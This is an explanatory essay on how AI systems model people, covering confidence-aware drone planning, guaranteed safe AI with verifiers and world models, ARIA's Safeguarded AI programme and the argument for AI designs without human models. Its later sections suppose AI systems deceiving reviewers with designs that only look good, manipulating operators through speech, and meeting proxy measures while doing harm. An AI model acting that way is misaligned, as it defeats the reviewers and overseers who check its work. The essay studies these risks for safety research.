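*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that has to cross a room where a person is walking. The drone's crude model of the person assumes she is heading for one of a few known places by the shortest route and chooses her steps according to the Boltzmann formula. From this the drone calculates how likely she is to be at each spot on the floor over the next few seconds.

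The drone's model of a person fails when she responds to something the model leaves out, such as spilt coffee that she walks around but the drone can't detect. Fisac and colleagues treat β, which usually measures how reliably a person chooses, as the drone's confidence in its model of her. The drone predicts a narrow path to her goal when β is high, but when β is low its predictions spread over much of the room, so it gives her more space.

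The drone updates this confidence each time it observes her movement. Suppose it begins with a 90 per cent probability that high confidence is right, and she takes a sidestep that has a probability of 0.01 under high confidence and 0.2 under low confidence. That step reduces the probability that high confidence is right to about 31 per cent, and a second such step reduces it to about 2 per cent. Older observations gradually count for less, so the drone's confidence can recover when she walks normally again.

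The planner rejects a route if the chance of a collision at any moment is above a set limit, which was 1 per cent in the tests. This rule slightly understates a route's total risk because it is based only on the most dangerous moment and doesn't add up the smaller risks at other moments. But the risks at neighbouring moments are closely related, and the drone keeps recalculating its route as the person moves, so it can change course if the danger grows.

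To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated drones flying around them. One drone adjusted its confidence, while the other two had fixed confidence, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people avoided the coffee, the adjustable drone kept further away from them than the other two did and reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a place that was not in the model, all three kept similar distances, but the adjustable drone was several seconds faster.

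The drone detects that its model has stopped working, but not that the coffee is the reason. Detecting the failure is far easier than explaining it and requires nothing like general intelligence. More recent work, such as *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), aims to speed up the calculations.

The 2018 method covers only one person and assumes that she doesn't react to the drone. It also depends on early warning. If someone walking at a metre per second changes direction, the system can detect it while she is still some way off. But the pension trustee in the earlier examples might approve a ruinous investment after a thousand normal decisions, none of which would have lowered a system's confidence in its predictions.

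### Planning for everything a person could do

An *over-approximation* is a set of possible behaviours wide enough to contain whatever the person does. The robot plans to be safe against all of them, so it doesn't need early warning. For a walker, the simplest such set is a circle. If she can't move faster than v metres per second, then after t seconds she must be within vt metres of where she started. Drawing the circle requires no knowledge of her goals, and it will always contain her as long as the speed limit is right.

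The disadvantage is overcaution. In the drone study, the room is 3.66 metres on each side and the person walks at about one metre per second, so she can reach any corner from the middle in 2.6 seconds. The drone flies at no more than a quarter of a metre per second in any one direction, so she could always catch it if she tried, and no flight is safe against every movement she could make. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and "liveness", roughly the ability to get anything done, and conclude that designers must choose an acceptable level of risk.

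Cars have the same problem. Suppose a pedestrian on the kerb could be in front of a passing car within half a second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 3.5 metres per second (about 13 kilometres per hour) or less, so it would have to drive that slowly past everyone on the pavement. Engineers can reduce the range of behaviours the car must allow for by assuming, for example, that a pedestrian who is looking at the car won't step out. Each such assumption makes the car more useful but may turn out to be false.

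*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) outlines a self-driving system with monitors that check whether its assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over. The backup relies on weaker assumptions and guarantees only a core set of safety rules. The paper also warns that people may adapt. If human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, a million safe miles driven before that change are no longer good evidence of safety.

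### Proofs about a world with people in it

The self-driving system is one example of *guaranteed safe AI*, a much broader proposal that adds three components to an AI system. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally by proving it, or at least by calculating an upper limit on the probability that the system won't.

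Nobody has to understand how the AI works inside, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. Errors in the model add up over time, as a predictor's errors do over a long proof. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, if the model may be wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, a proof of safety for 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of actual safety.

The world model will often have to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues call it "dubious" to assume that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable to its users, and add that such a model would itself be an AGI. They give no argument for this, and their proposal is designed to avoid needing one. The world model instead contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. This extends over-approximation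 from people's movements to anything they might do.

In chess, for example, suppose designers want to prove that a program can't lose within its opponent's next three moves. The world model needs only the rules of chess and the assumption that the opponent may play any legal move, so the proof would hold however well the opponent plays. A predictor of human moves like Maia would not help, because even a very unlikely move might win. With about 35 legal moves each time, the verifier has to check about 43,000 sequences of replies.

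The set can also contain ranges of probabilities. Suppose an accident happens only if a worker ignores a warning and a separate safety switch fails, which it does one time in 1,000. If between 5 and 30 per cent of workers ignore such warnings, the risk is at most 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 10,000. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, the designers don't need to know how often workers ignore warnings. The accuracy they need from a human model depends on the safety property and on how well the rest of the system works.

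### Whether the world model must be as capable as the AI

Critics of the proposal doubt that wide sets help much in harder cases. For example, an AI might write software with a security flaw that only it knows about. If the world model can't tell flawed code from safe code, it has to treat all code as possibly harmful, and the verifier would block all of it. To let useful code through, the model must recognise flaws about as well as the AI can, so building the model might take nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

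Defenders reply that the model only has to predict the quantities that matter to the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. Cryptographers can prove that a protocol is secure, under certain assumptions, without predicting the people who use it. A proof that an AI system never tampers with a particular sensor might need similarly little modelling.

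The critics answer that existing tools can already handle cases like the bridge. They argue that for more ambitious safety properties, almost anything might influence the outcome, so predicting the relevant quantities could be as hard as predicting everything. The defenders' best example, a detailed model of the human body, falls between these extremes. With such a model, it might be possible to prove that a new drug is not toxic, which existing tools cannot do, and the model would need no information about what people think. Nobody has built one, but the example suggests that proving some valuable safety properties requires deep knowledge of one subject and very little of others.

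In another reply, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. Such an AI must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to model at all, but it only shows that such a model could exist inside a dangerous AI, where people might be unable to read it.

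### Ruling out manipulation by speech

An over-approximation can protect against some manipulation without a model of how persuasion works. Suppose an AI advises the operators of a chemical plant, and the specification requires the pressure in a tank to stay below a limit. If an automatic valve keeps the pressure below that limit whichever buttons the operators press, the verifier can prove that the tank is safe for every possible sequence of buttons, including those the operators would press if the AI had deceived them.

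The proof works because the operators can affect the tank only by pressing buttons. It is much harder to prove that the AI will never persuade them of something in a way they would have objected to beforehand. If the world model allows every possible reaction to every sentence, the verifier can't approve even "The meeting is at three." If it allows a narrower set of reactions, it has to represent which arguments convince people and which methods of persuasion they would accept, and the latter is what a predicted overseer would judge. A capable AI might also find sentences that cause reactions outside the set.

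Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the similar problem of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on all sorts of facts, so the specification would require a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. They could also replace harm with something easier to measure, but a powerful AI may satisfy the measure and still do harm.

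Designers can also restrict what the AI can say. If it can only choose one of four timetables that people have written, its choice conveys at most two bits of information, and people can examine all four timetables in advance. This leaves the AI very little room to manipulate people, but it also removes most of the reasons for asking an AI for advice.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has supported work on these ideas through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme, initially directed by Dalrymple. The programme set out to build a common language and platform for formal world models, specifications and proofs.

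A second part of the programme was supposed to fund a team to develop the AI capabilities that the approach needs, but ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In November 2025, it explained that the last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that its leaders expected many of these capabilities to arrive without the programme's help (ARIA, 2025). ARIA expanded the work on the language and platform instead. In 2026, Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple, and the programme turned towards practical applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

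ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices.

Worst-case models of people work fairly well in security. The people who matter most there are attackers, and a proof can cover every input they could send to a program, so nobody has to predict what they will try. But even this set of behaviours can be too narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers have broken into by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

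A successful proof about Android code would provide little evidence that the approach can handle advice or persuasion. Dalrymple has become cautious about how soon strong guarantees will be available. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he told *The Guardian* that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time, and that the most realistic course was to work on technical ways to control AI systems and limit the damage they could do.

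### The case for leaving people out

In 2019, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that researchers should put more effort into safe AI designs that don't model people. Their main reasons apply whether or not a human model is a general AI system.

One reason to leave human models out of an AI is that they make its work harder to check. Suppose a city has an AI design its public transport, and experts review the result. If the AI knows about transport but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also models what they approve of, it may produce a design that only looks good, because such a design may be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of knowledge.

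The effect could be large. Suppose half of the designs an AI submits are good, and the reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. Now suppose a model of the reviewers helps the AI disguise its bad designs so well that 80 per cent of them pass. Then only about 53 per cent of the approved designs are good. The model could be very simple, and might only need to include the fact that the reviewers never read the night-bus timetable.

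Leaving out the human model does not fully solve this problem. If the reviewers reject a design, engineers will probably modify the AI and try again, and after enough attempts they may produce a version that fools the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because such selection happens only when people review a version of the system, whereas an AI with a human model can tailor every design to the reviewers while still working on it.

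They also worry about bugs, because a programming error that reverses an AI's goal is likely to do much more harm if the goal was human welfare than if it was solving puzzles. If an error leads an AI to work against its operators, knowledge of the mistakes people tend to make would help it deceive them. An AI that accurately represents what people value and tries to satisfy those values could also become a target for extortion, since others could threaten those values to influence it.

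Two further concerns do depend on how closely the model resembles a person. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people who pursue goals might develop a part that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling made the second problem only slightly more likely.

Garrabrant later said he worried most about whether overseers could tell good behaviour from bad. He thought that with many years of research they might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI that is supposed to think about people is trying to help them or to manipulate them. Any sign of a model of humans could serve as an alarm in an AI built only for physics, but not in a personal assistant, which is supposed to have one.

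### What such systems would give up

*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that the approach has serious difficulties. Somebody has to turn each useful goal into a task that makes no reference to people, and explicit task descriptions usually leave out something people care about. The system will still receive some information about people, since even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever chose it. For many tasks, copying aspects of human thinking may also be the best way to perform well.

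One critic attributed the loss of performance to a lack of information about what people want. People want only a tiny fraction of the things an AI could do, and each yes-or-no fact about what they want can halve the possibilities, so twenty such facts are enough to pick one option out of a million. An AI needs many of these facts to be very useful, and an AI that has them must already understand people well. Methods for limiting an AI's side effects supply only a few, which may be enough to keep it from doing damage but not to determine what it should do.

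The critic therefore expected AI systems to contain human models unless developers could do without the most useful designs, which might happen under strong international agreement or if one developer were far ahead of the rest. Later events support this view. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested that AI trained in computer-generated environments would be less likely to acquire human models than AI trained on human text and video, but developers have built their most capable systems from language models trained on human text.

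Avoiding human models also weakens oversight. People who judge an AI's methods as well as its results may catch one that reaches a correct answer in a dangerous way. But an AI trained on judgements of its methods learns what people consider good reasoning, which is information about people. A design that excludes all such information has to rely on judging results alone, and these may not reveal a dangerous method until it is too late to prevent harm.

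Leaving people out looks most practical for scientific and technical work. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is very useful without modelling people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that interacts only with a program for checking proofs, so that it never learns to influence the outside world. It would still pick up a little information about mathematicians from published mathematics. The critic doubted, however, that this approach could produce good scientific reasoning in general, because learning it from people is much easier than discovering it from scratch.

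Designing public transport lies between these cases, since a good timetable depends on when people travel. But much of the planning would need only the number of passengers at each stop at each hour, and an AI could learn almost nothing from those counts about how experts will judge the finished design. The argument about independent checks is mainly an objection to modelling the reviewers, so an AI could have a rough model of the passengers and still leave the reviewers able to check its work.
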